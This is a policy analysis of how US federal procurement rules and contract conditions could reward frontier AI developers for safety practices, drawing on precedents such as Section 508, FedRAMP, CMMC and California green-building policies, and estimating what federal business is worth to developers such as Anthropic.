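# Federal procurement conditions as a reward for frontier AI safety compliance

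## How the federal government buys AI and attaches conditions

US federal agencies buy artificial intelligence much as they buy trucks or accounting software, through contracts whose terms the government mostly writes. A procurement condition is anything a seller must do, show or accept to win or keep such a contract. Several of the sellers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government could therefore use its contracts to reward safety by buying only from developers that test, secure and release their models carefully. This would require few new legal mechanisms, because agencies already attach conditions to nearly everything they buy.

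### Who sets the terms

Congress can write a purchasing condition into law, as it did in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) points out that the government's current framework for evaluating frontier models has no such statute behind it, and she doubts that one is needed.

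The president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turns into memoranda that bind agencies. For example, a July 2025 order against "woke AI" gave OMB until November 20 of that year to write guidance, after which agencies had to put matching terms into their contracts for large language models (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*).

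The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can buy from, and writes its own clauses for them. Within each agency, the contracting officer, who has the power to sign contracts, drafts the solicitation (the published request for offers), decides how to score the replies and picks a winner. Contracting officers can make a great deal of policy through these decisions, and outsiders see little of it.

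All of them work within the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal contracts. The FAR Council (2026), which maintains it, lists its members as OMB's procurement policy office, GSA, NASA and the Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025). Part 9 of the FAR covers who may receive a contract, Part 12 covers commercial products, Part 15 covers negotiated purchases, and Part 52 contains the standard clauses.

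The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is being rewritten. In April 2025 President Trump ordered that it keep only what statute or sound buying requires. According to the National Law Review, the FAR Council posted new text on a website in parts, without formally publishing it in the Federal Register, and gave agencies 30 days to adopt each part. Virtually all of them did, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Only afterwards did the council begin the ordinary process of proposing rules and taking public comment. The first four proposed rules are dated June 23, 2026 (Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026), and by September 18 the council had started eight of a planned twelve. On November 9 an OMB official still described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's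 *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). OMB (2026) also describes a proposed sunset process under which officials would review the rules at least every four years, which matters to anyone who hopes to put a lasting safety rule into the FAR.

### The class deviation

Agencies were able to adopt the new text so quickly by using class deviations, which are authorized departures from the FAR that cover more than one contract action. Under *1.404 Class deviations*, the head of a civilian agency or a senior delegate can approve one. The approving official should first consult the chair of an interagency council, but can skip this step if the matter is urgent. The Defense Department has its own procedure. An agency that wants the departure to be permanent is supposed to propose a change to the FAR "if appropriate", which gives it some discretion.

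A recent case outside AI shows how quickly the government can attach conditions to its contracts. On March 26, 2026, President Trump issued an order against racially discriminatory diversity programs at federal contractors. In *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses (2026), told contracting officers to insert a new clause in new solicitations from April 27, 32 days after the order, and in existing contracts by July 24. If a contractor refused the change, the officer was to consider ending the contract "for convenience", which the government has a standing right to do without alleging any fault.

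An administration could add a frontier safety clause through the same process used for diversity programs, subject to any limits the courts place on the clause's content. The next administration could remove it just as quickly.

### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is a contract between the agency and the developer. Every condition then binds the developer directly.

Agencies can also order from a GSA schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance. A change to the master contract applies to every customer, and Koses instructed officers to write their modifications to cover both existing and future orders. The overhaul would send more purchases through contracts like these. Wiley explains that the proposed Part 8 would require agencies to use certain governmentwide contracts, still to be designated, unless the head of the contracting activity approved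 an exception. If AI models ended up on a "required use" contract, any condition GSA put in it would be close to a rule for the whole civilian government. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models from several developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for the platform.

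Many agencies will instead get a model as part of another product or service. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon offers access to the model alongside storage and computing, and the agency may buy that cloud service from a reseller. The proposed Part 16 would make such purchases easier by letting agencies treat metered services as fixed-price buys, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). An agency may also get the model in an application built by an integrator, a contractor that assembles systems from other firms' products. Palantir, for instance, announced in 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude inside its software for defense and intelligence agencies. In these arrangements, the developer can be two or three contracts away from the government.

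The last route is the "other transaction", an agreement that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. Congress has authorized the Defense Department and some other agencies to sign these agreements, which they use chiefly for research and prototypes. A prototype agreement can lead to a production award without a new competition if the agency held one for the original agreement. Most procurement statutes and the FAR's standard clauses do not apply, so the two sides negotiate nearly all the terms themselves. A minimum safety requirement written into the FAR would therefore not cover these agreements, but an agency that cared about safety could bargain for unusual terms with very little process.

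### Where a condition can sit

Procurement conditions can be product conditions, which cover the system an agency is buying as the agency will use it, or developer conditions, which cover how the company trains, tests, secures and releases its models for everyone. Procurement officials are far more used to product conditions, and the rules reflect that.

Before any award, the contracting officer must find the company "responsible". The overhauled Part 9, in *FAR Overhaul*, lists the tests: adequate money, the ability to meet the schedule, a satisfactory record of performance and integrity, suitable organization and controls, and the necessary equipment. For an AI purchase, the officer might ask whether the developer can protect its model from theft for the life of the contract. The controls test includes safety programs, but only those "applicable to materials to be produced or services to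 be performed". Because the finding concerns the firm's ability to carry out one contract, an agency would have to argue for extending it to how a developer tests models for its other customers.

The old FAR provided a better basis for a frontier safety standard. Its section on "special standards" told contracting officers to work with specialists and set extra responsibility tests where a particular purchase needed them. The overhaul removed that section, and the GSA memorandum on Part 9 says only that the material may move to non-regulatory guidance. The removal doesn't prohibit a frontier safety standard, but an officer who wants one now has less text to cite.

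A floor is a pass/fail condition that a seller must meet to receive the contract. An agency could, for example, refuse to consider any model that CAISI had not tested. National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) explains that the proposed Part 15 would treat an offer as deficient if it failed to conform to a material term of the solicitation, and would give officers more latitude to negotiate over lesser weaknesses. A safety floor would therefore have to be a material term, or a seller could try to negotiate over it. Part 9 already provides one kind of floor, the qualification requirement, under which a product must pass a test before award and goes on a list of qualified products. If a listed product stops meeting the standard, the agency can remove it without advance notice, as long as it promptly tells the supplier why.

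A discriminator is a feature that an agency does not require but that raises a seller's rating against competitors. The executive order of June 2, 2026, for example, set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities ("covered frontier models"). Tillipman suggests that an agency could score a developer higher for having taken part. She thinks discriminators are often stronger than floors at the start, because sellers adjust before anyone has announced a mandate, and that they tend to become floors later. Her view rests on long experience with contractors rather than on measurement. It also assumes real competition for the contract, because a higher rating does little for a developer whose model the agency was going to buy anyway.

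Once the parties sign, conditions take the form of contract clauses. GSA's new clause on language models, in effect from October 19, 2026, sets rules for how sellers handle government data and overrides the seller's own commercial terms. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that industry will continue to object to the override. The overhaul's proposed Part 12, by contrast, would press agencies to buy commercial products on terms close to those a private customer gets, and each added clause moves a deal further from those terms.

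A certification is a signed statement of fact by the seller. A developer might certify that it ran the dangerous-capability tests it promised in its published safety policy. A seller that will not provide a required certification gets a chance to fix the problem. If it still does not provide the certification, the contracting officer may find it not responsible.

The harshest condition is exclusion. An agency can suspend a contractor or debar it for a period, which puts it on a list that officers across the government must check before making an award. A developer caught faking its test results would be an obvious candidate. But Part 9 allows these measures only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment", so an official could not debar a careless developer simply to make an example of it. Agencies can also exclude suppliers under other laws, for example through the supply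 chain risk designation that the Defense Department applied to Anthropic in 2026.

### Flowdown and false certification

Flowdown passes a contract's duties from the main contractor to its subcontractors and suppliers. Without it, a condition in a reseller's contract would not bind the developer.

Some clauses require contractors to pass them on to subcontractors. The diversity clause binds subcontractors "at any tier", but GSA had to add it to a separate list of clauses that contractors must pass on to commercial suppliers before it could work this way for ordinary commercial goods. A safety clause would need the same treatment, since frontier developers are commercial suppliers. The data clause for language models is narrower. It applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, and only to the extent that they handle government data. A developer might have no obligations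 under it if its model runs in someone else's cloud and it never sees the agency's data.

Contractors also pass duties on to subcontractors and AI developers voluntarily, because they fear liability under the False Claims Act. The Act makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for federal money, or knowingly making a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a private whistleblower can bring the suit and keep a share of the recovery. If a contractor certifies that its AI system meets a requirement, and the model's developer has failed to meet it without telling the contractor, the contractor may be the one sued. Tillipman argues that this gives contractors an incentive to write audit rights, incident reporting and limits on training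 into subcontracts and the terms for using a developer's model, even where no clause requires them to.

The falsehood must be material, meaning that it would tend to affect the decision to pay. Agencies have begun to declare materiality in advance. Under the diversity clause, the contractor acknowledges that compliance is material, and the Energy Department has treated its AI neutrality principles the same way. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a term a condition of payment is relevant to materiality and does not automatically establish it. For AI safety, the wording of the promise probably matters more, because a promise like "We develop AI responsibly" is usually too vague to prove false, unlike "We ran these tests on this model before release."

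### A contract as a selective incentive

The case for using contracts as a reward rests on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he asked why groups often fail to pursue a goal that every member shares. If everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, each member does better by letting the others contribute. He argued that large groups that succeed usually compel their members to contribute or offer them some other benefit. American farm organizations, for example, gave members access to insurance and other business services. Olson called a benefit given only to those who contribute to a shared good a selective incentive.

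Much safety work by competing developers has this structure. If one company spends months testing a model for dangerous capabilities, or delays a release to fix a flaw, the lower risk of a disaster benefits the public and every rival, which would otherwise share in the backlash. That company alone bears the expense and the lost sales. Suppose the work costs *c* and the company's own share of the benefit is *b*. If *b* is smaller than *c*, a company considering only its own interest will skip the work, even if the total benefit to everyone is many times *c*. If the government offers a contract worth *v* in profit only to companies that do the work, such a company will do it when *b* + *v* exceeds *c*. The government can make *v* selective because it chooses its suppliers individually, so a company can't earn a contract through a rival's safety work.

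Olson's argument does not fit this case perfectly. Some safety work already pays for itself because customers want well-behaved models, so rewarding it would not produce more of it. Olson also acknowledged that in a small group one member may gain enough to provide the good alone, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The practical difficulty is that a developer that loses its direct contract can still earn federal money through a cloud company or an integrator, keeping much of *v* without doing the safety work.

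## The argument for rewarding safe developers with contracts, and earlier cases

For federal contracts to work as a selective incentive for safety, several things have to be true at once. Written out as premises, they are:

1. Federal business is worth enough to a frontier developer to change its conduct.
2. Contract terms can reach the developer's safety practices.
3. The buyer can tell which developers comply.
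4. The law allows such terms.
5. The people who set the terms want safety.

If all five hold, some developers will do safety work they would otherwise have skipped. Proponents often add that practices a company adopts for the government carry over to the models it sells to everyone.

The premises depend on one another. A more demanding condition costs more to meet, so the contract has to be worth more. Weak checking reduces the incentive to comply, because a developer that skips the work may get the contract anyway. Suppose the contract brings $100 million in profit, the safety work costs $30 million, and the developer gains another $5 million from the work itself. If the agency catches every cheat, the developer does the work. If the agency catches one cheat in five, skipping the work saves $30 million and costs only $25 million on average (the $5 million benefit, plus a one-in-five chance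 of losing $100 million). With imperfect checking, the earlier test changes from *b* + *v* > *c* to *b* + *pv* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of detection. A fine for cheating can make up for weak checking, but in this example it would have to exceed $25 million.

Officials can use the same contract clauses for almost any aim, so the clauses promote safety only if officials want them to. *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, calls buying with policy goals in mind "a time-honored and often appropriate strategy". It also warns that the government was rewriting its purchasing rules so that AI companies could no longer refuse uses such as mass surveillance. Aims also change with administrations. Congress canceled the rules under the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order, which tied contracts to a company's labor-law record, within three months of President Obama's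 leaving office.

Practices can spread within a company if selling everyone the version built for the government is cheaper than making separate versions. They can also spread between companies if private buyers start asking for what the government asks for, or if federal demand attracts testers and consultants whom anyone can hire. The argument relies most on this spread when the government uses product conditions, because a contract that covers only the agency's own copy would protect the public only if the practice spread. A contract that required a developer to test all its models before release would protect the public directly.

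### Who has made the argument

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) applies the argument most directly to frontier developers. Brad Carson, the advocacy group's president, wrote it to President Trump on May 11, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised fears that cyberattacks would become easier. He proposed "conditioning federal contracts on having completed the established pre-deployment evaluation" and on "receiving a greenlight for release". The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and CAISI would help design it.

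Carson wanted the review to apply to developers above a certain size rather than to particular models, because a system's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around the model. His threshold was $100 million a year spent on computation for training frontier models, or $500 million in annual AI revenue. He also asked for rules requiring reviewers to recuse themselves if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer, and he urged the president to work with Congress on a more lasting statute. Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) called the contracts "lucrative", but Carson did not estimate their value to a developer.

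Earlier writers mostly focused on the AI that agencies themselves use. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, presented procurement as a way to support responsible AI use. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* argued more modestly that federal spending should not "operate at cross purposes" with the government's efforts to reduce AI risks. That would stop the government from paying for harm without necessarily rewarding anyone for safety.

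*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) went further by proposing to sort AI systems by risk, write safety practices into contracts and audit the riskier systems. Schoemaker, an Air Force officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites similar calls from 2023, including a letter to OMB from Representatives Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens, and Senate testimony by the academic Rayid Ghani and by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

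Schoemaker also writes that companies change their processes to satisfy federal buyers, and that "they often pass these requirements onto the commercial side of their business as well". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* similarly claims that the government's approach to AI shapes "standards that ripple through industries". Schoemaker's main evidence is that the federal cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" around the world. He takes that phrase from a summary of public comments written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also wrote the framework. Many private companies adopted the framework voluntarily, so its popularity doesn't show that contracts caused it to spread. Earlier purchasing rules provide better tests of whether contracts have that effect.

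### Accessible software and secure clouds

Tillipman uses Section 508, the accessibility law, as an example of a federal purchasing standard that became the standard for the wider market. Sellers had to document how far their products met the standard. Tillipman writes that other public bodies and large companies then began asking for the same document, and that sellers found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

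Her account is plausible, but she gives no figures, such as how many commercial products met the standard before and after the law. Private companies also faced lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which gave them another reason to make their products accessible.

Several conditions helped Section 508 work. The government published its standard, so any buyer could copy the requirement. Agencies could usually choose among several sellers. Once a company has made a program accessible, every copy is accessible at no extra cost. The law has worked without mandatory outside assessors, probably because false claims are easy to expose. A blind employee soon finds out whether a screen reader works with the payroll system. But an agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters will not find out through that use if the developer tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

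Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an outside auditor compares a cloud service with a public baseline of security controls and reports to both the company and the government. A government official then decides whether to authorize the service. The program began as OMB guidance and quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law.

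Schoemaker argues that FedRAMP's auditors were accepted because the program needed relatively few audits and the government kept the final decision. The common baseline also spares each agency from repeating the whole security analysis. This makes an audit more valuable to the seller, which can use one assessment to pursue many customers.

FedRAMP's security requirements have spread beyond the agencies, mainly through other contracts. Defense contractors that store certain sensitive information in an outside cloud must choose a provider with security equivalent to FedRAMP's. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled allegations that included failing to do this. There is less evidence that ordinary commercial customers have benefited. Amazon and Microsoft run separate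 cloud regions for government customers, so a bank doesn't automatically get the version an agency gets.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a tiered scheme for checking whether defense contractors protect sensitive information. The Defense Department created it after years of letting contractors vouch for themselves.

The underlying duty dates from an interim rule of December 2015. Contractors that held "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret material such as engineering drawings, had to follow a NIST list of security controls. They had until December 31, 2017 to comply and attested to their own compliance, according to workshop slides from the defense industry association NDIA (2019).

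Most contractors seem not to have complied. Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found many controls missing, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. In PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency says that only 25 percent of the companies his agency had assessed over several years complied. These companies may not have been typical of all suppliers, but both figures suggest that self-assessment was a poor guide to actual security.

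According to the program's rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from self-attestation. Its original plan would have required outside audits of 221,286 companies. Suppliers objected to the burden, and Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, argued that private assessors would take over the government's decision about who was qualified to bid. After about 850 public comments, the department cut the number of companies to 78,085.

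The requirements did not start appearing in contracts until November 10, 2025. According to Wiley's *Additional Analysis on DOD's Final Rule* (2025), the department planned to require at least a self-assessment for new contracts in the first year of a three-year phase-in. The second phase, with wider use of outside audits, was due to begin a year later. The department suspended that phase on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start. In a class deviation of September 3, it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, as MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports. Nearly eleven years after the interim rule, the department was again relying mainly on contractors' own assessments.

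Cost was the main reason for the pause. In announcing it, the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the estimates are roughly comparable, most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the standard rather than from the outside assessment. The department's own earlier estimates, which left out the cost of the security controls, were $37,000 and $14,300 a year. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a shortage of assessors. The department feared that small suppliers would leave the defense market, according to *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026).

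CMMC had a public standard, but contractors often could not tell which information it covered. At a congressional hearing reported in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, witnesses said that inconsistent markings led companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needed protection. One witness, Lyndon Lattie, said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes. He wanted the Pentagon to mark information more clearly instead of lowering the standard. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, objected more broadly that "compliance doesn't equal security," because she regards an assessment as a check at one point in time.

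Even so, the requirement kept some of its effect. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey in which 78.2 percent of contractors were still working toward certification or already had it from an outside assessor. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, and many respondents may have expected the government to bring the requirement back. But a company that has already paid for security work, or written it into its own contracts, has some reason to continue it when the government stops requiring it.

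The False Claims Act also gives contractors a reason to assess themselves honestly, although enforcement is slow. In the ILC case, the Justice Department alleged false claims going back to January 2018, and the companies settled for $13 million in November 2026. The department did not need to identify a data breach to bring the case.

### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of how government purchasing standards spread to the private sector comes from city construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Some required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points-based rating run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. They looked at policies that covered only the city's own buildings, and asked whether private developers in those cities also registered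 more projects for LEED.

Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener, so their private developers might have built this way anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities by population and by the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental taste. They left out California's four largest cities because the state had no comparable cities to match them with. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one. The two groups were also similar in income, education and other measures not used in the matching.

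Each year under a policy was associated with about 2.1 more private LEED registrations. Simcoe and Toffel express this as a 30 percent increase over the average city's total of 7.4 registrations for the whole period. They also compared 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did with 291 similar cities. The neighbors gained 0.15 registrations a year, or 12 percent. Officials favoring green projects when they issued permits might explain the increase in adopting cities, but not the one in neighboring cities, where those officials had no power over permits.

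The size of the effect is uncertain. When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends before and after adoption, the increase in adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in neighboring cities was. An earlier version of the study, NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, gave a much larger estimate, with LEED spreading "nearly twice as fast" in adopting cities. The study counts registrations, which declare an intention to seek the rating, and doesn't measure energy savings. Simcoe and Toffel describe the wider evidence on LEED buildings' running costs as mixed.

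Simcoe and Toffel also tried to work out why the standard spread. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, as it should have been if the policies had mainly raised awareness. About 22 percent more architects, contractors and other professionals passed the LEED exam in adopting cities, though this result is only weakly significant. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that developers had been waiting for professionals who knew the standard, while the professionals had been waiting for developers to want it, and that cities broke the deadlock by guaranteeing some demand.

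Private developers also had their own reasons to take part, since LEED buildings rented for 3 to 5 percent more. Registration and certification cost about $2,500, and the extra design work and paperwork came to roughly $30,000 for a typical project, not counting any more expensive materials. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their findings where the government buys only a small share of the product, the seller gains little directly, or the standard is already mature.

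### How the frontier AI market compares

There are far fewer frontier developers than defense contractors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal scheme that would cover only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". The government could audit all of them without tens of thousands of assessments, and each could easily afford a $600,000 bill. The problems that stalled CMMC would therefore be much smaller. But having few sellers also weakens the government's bargaining position. An agency can usually replace one maker of accounting software with another, whereas excluding a leading AI developer might leave it with a noticeably worse model. The Defense Department suspended its audits partly because it feared losing suppliers, and it might fear losing a frontier developer even more.

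The biggest gap is the lack of a public standard. Accessible software, secure clouds, defense contractors' networks and green buildings all had published requirements that sellers could work toward. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. The executive order of June 2 calls for a classified benchmark, which is meant to identify models with dangerous cyber abilities, not to show that a developer handles them well. A hospital or bank can't copy a requirement it isn't allowed to read, so a classified standard would make it much harder for private buyers to spread the practice.

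Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (Mintz, 2026). In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, includes a section on audits by independent verification organizations. Federal purchasing could help independent auditing grow, as city purchasing helped green building. Testing firms may hesitate to hire specialists until they have reliable customers, and developers can't easily submit to audits that nobody is equipped to perform. A contract requirement would guarantee some demand, although the government's voluntary testing already meets part of it for free.

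FedRAMP, in which private auditors do the assessments and the government makes the decision, would be a natural model. Schoemaker expects outside audits of AI to be feasible because each would cover a single system rather than a company's practices as a whole. But many of the practices that matter most for frontier safety belong to the company, such as how it protects its models from theft and who can stop a release. Auditors would therefore have to examine organizations, as they do under CMMC, though there would be far fewer to examine.

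Safety work probably sets a frontier developer back more through delay or a less capable product than through audit fees. Whether a safety practice spreads will depend partly on whether private customers value it. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, much as tenants paid more for LEED buildings. They have less reason to pay extra because a developer held back a model that could help someone make a weapon, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

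Whether a procurement condition also benefits private customers depends in part on how easily a developer can sell the government a separate version. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that GSA's draft AI clause could force "federal-only product forks". Anthropic had already introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in 2025. Developers can change filters and usage limits for one customer quite cheaply, but training a separate frontier model is very expensive. Private customers are therefore more likely to benefit from a condition on how a developer trains or secures its main model than from one on the filters in an agency's copy.

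## How much federal business is worth to a frontier developer

Federal agencies pay frontier developers far less than private customers do. In 2025 several developers offered their models to agencies for a dollar or less, and Anthropic told investors in 2026 that contracts with government agencies brought in under 1 percent of its annual revenue. If the contract price were all that mattered, the first premise would fail for any safety practice that costs a developer a lot of money. It could still hold for cheap practices, or where losing federal business also means losing private customers.

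### The one-dollar deals

Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates one price with a software company on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a OneGov agreement that gave each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1, regardless of how many users it had. The earlier schedule price was $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI also included 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, training materials and a user community for federal employees.

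OpenAI's competitors followed within weeks. Anthropic also charged $1 and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok. Meta's Llama models were already free to download, so its agreement with GSA involved no price.

Three of the AI deals were due to expire at the end of September 2026, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. FedScoop found differing renewal terms on the website of Carahsoft, a distributor that sells to the government. Google's customers would have to start paying per user, while OpenAI's subscriptions would lapse unless agencies signed up again. Anthropic listed an end date but no renewal terms. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), an official said that some companies had agreed to extend their offers and others were considering new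 ones.

GSA announced that OpenAI's new agreement replaced the flat $1 fee with a 50 percent discount and usage-based charges. It runs from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. OpenAI also offered verified government bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, which helps cyber defenders find vulnerabilities.

Federal spending under these terms will depend on how much agencies use the models, but the old schedule price allows a rough estimate. The one-dollar deal covered more than 2 million executive branch workers, according to *OpenAI announces deal to offer ChatGPT to US executive branch* (Axon, 2025). If agencies bought each worker one subscription at $191, they would spend about $382 million a year. Four developers sharing that equally would receive about $96 million each. This estimate may be too high, because many workers would never use a subscription, or too low, because an agency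 that runs AI agents around the clock could use far more computing than a worker asking a chatbot questions.

### Defense awards

The Defense Department has offered larger potential sums. In June and July 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI prototype awards with a ceiling of $200 million each, which is the most the department may spend. The trade press treated these awards as huge, as in PubKGroup's *Pentagon Awards Mega Contracts to Musk-Owned Company, Other Firms*. The department's notice of OpenAI's award listed an initial obligation, the money actually committed, of just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

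The department could add money as the work went on, so the initial obligation isn't a measure of what OpenAI eventually earned, but it shows why adding up the ceilings would exaggerate the reward. The department has since put models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, without announcing what it pays each company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock listing shows that the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would total about $67.8 billion. A full $200 million from the Defense Department in a single year would add 0.3 percent.

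Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from government agency contracts, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which carries a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and 1 percent of that would be $46 million. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, 1 percent of a full year's revenue would be $678 million. Actual revenue from agency contracts in 2026 is probably well below that, because President Trump told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

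The figure may also miss federal agencies' spending on Claude through Anthropic's cloud partners, Amazon and Google, since that spending might not count as government agency contracts. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through these partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

Over the same nine months, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. That average is more than five times what all its government agency contracts together were worth. If one of those customers insisted on an independent safety audit, Anthropic would have a much stronger financial reason to agree than if an agency asked.

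### When a contract pays for a safety practice

The earlier test, *b* + *pv* > *c*, left out side benefits that a developer might lose along with its federal contracts, such as credibility with other customers. If *S* is the yearly value of those benefits, a developer that cares only about profit will adopt a required safety practice when

*q*(*V* + *S*) > *C*

Here *V* is the developer's yearly profit on federal business, and *C* is the yearly cost of the practice minus anything the practice earns by itself. *q* is the chance that non-compliance would lose the developer the contract, which requires the agency to notice it and act.

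Take *V* to be $100 million. This is generous, since the $96 million estimate above was for revenue, and a developer has to pay for the computing it sells. That is still only about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

Suppose the government requires a safety review that delays a new model by a month, and the delay costs the developer 2 percent of that month's revenue. Anthropic was earning about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, so it would lose about $113 million. Without side benefits, the federal contracts would not make up for this loss, even if the developer were certain to lose them by refusing the review (*q* = 1).

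The table shows how large *V* + *S* would have to be for four practices. All the costs are assumptions, although the two delay costs are based on Anthropic's reported revenue.

| Practice | Assumed yearly cost | Needed if *q* = 1 | Needed if *q* = 0.5 | Needed if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Larger testing program | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million | $150 million |
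| One-month delay costing 2% of a month's revenue | $113 million | $113 million | $226 million | $565 million |
| One-month delay costing 10% of a month's revenue | $565 million | $565 million | $1.13 billion | $2.83 billion |

If *V* is $100 million and there are no side benefits, the contracts could justify the cost of an audit even if the agency caught and punished only one violation in five. They could justify the larger testing program if the agency caught and punished about one in three, but they could not justify either delay.

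The 2 percent figure matters most and has the least evidence behind it, and it may well be too low. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters, or about 14 percent a month if the growth was even. That was a slowdown, and the AI commentator thezvi attributes it largely to Anthropic's models falling behind its rivals' in practical quality (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If customers move that quickly to whichever model works best, being a month late could cost a lot more than 2 percent. Lower sales also wouldn't save Anthropic much money, because it has committed to roughly $450 billion of cloud computing and can't cancel most of it.

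But a delay costs less when competitors face the same one. Much of the loss in this example comes from customers who buy a rival's newer model during the delay. If every leading developer wanted federal business and had to pass the same review, none would gain many customers from the others, and *C* would fall for all of them. With rewards this small, however, one developer could give up its federal contracts and release its models a month early, and the others would then face the full cost of waiting.

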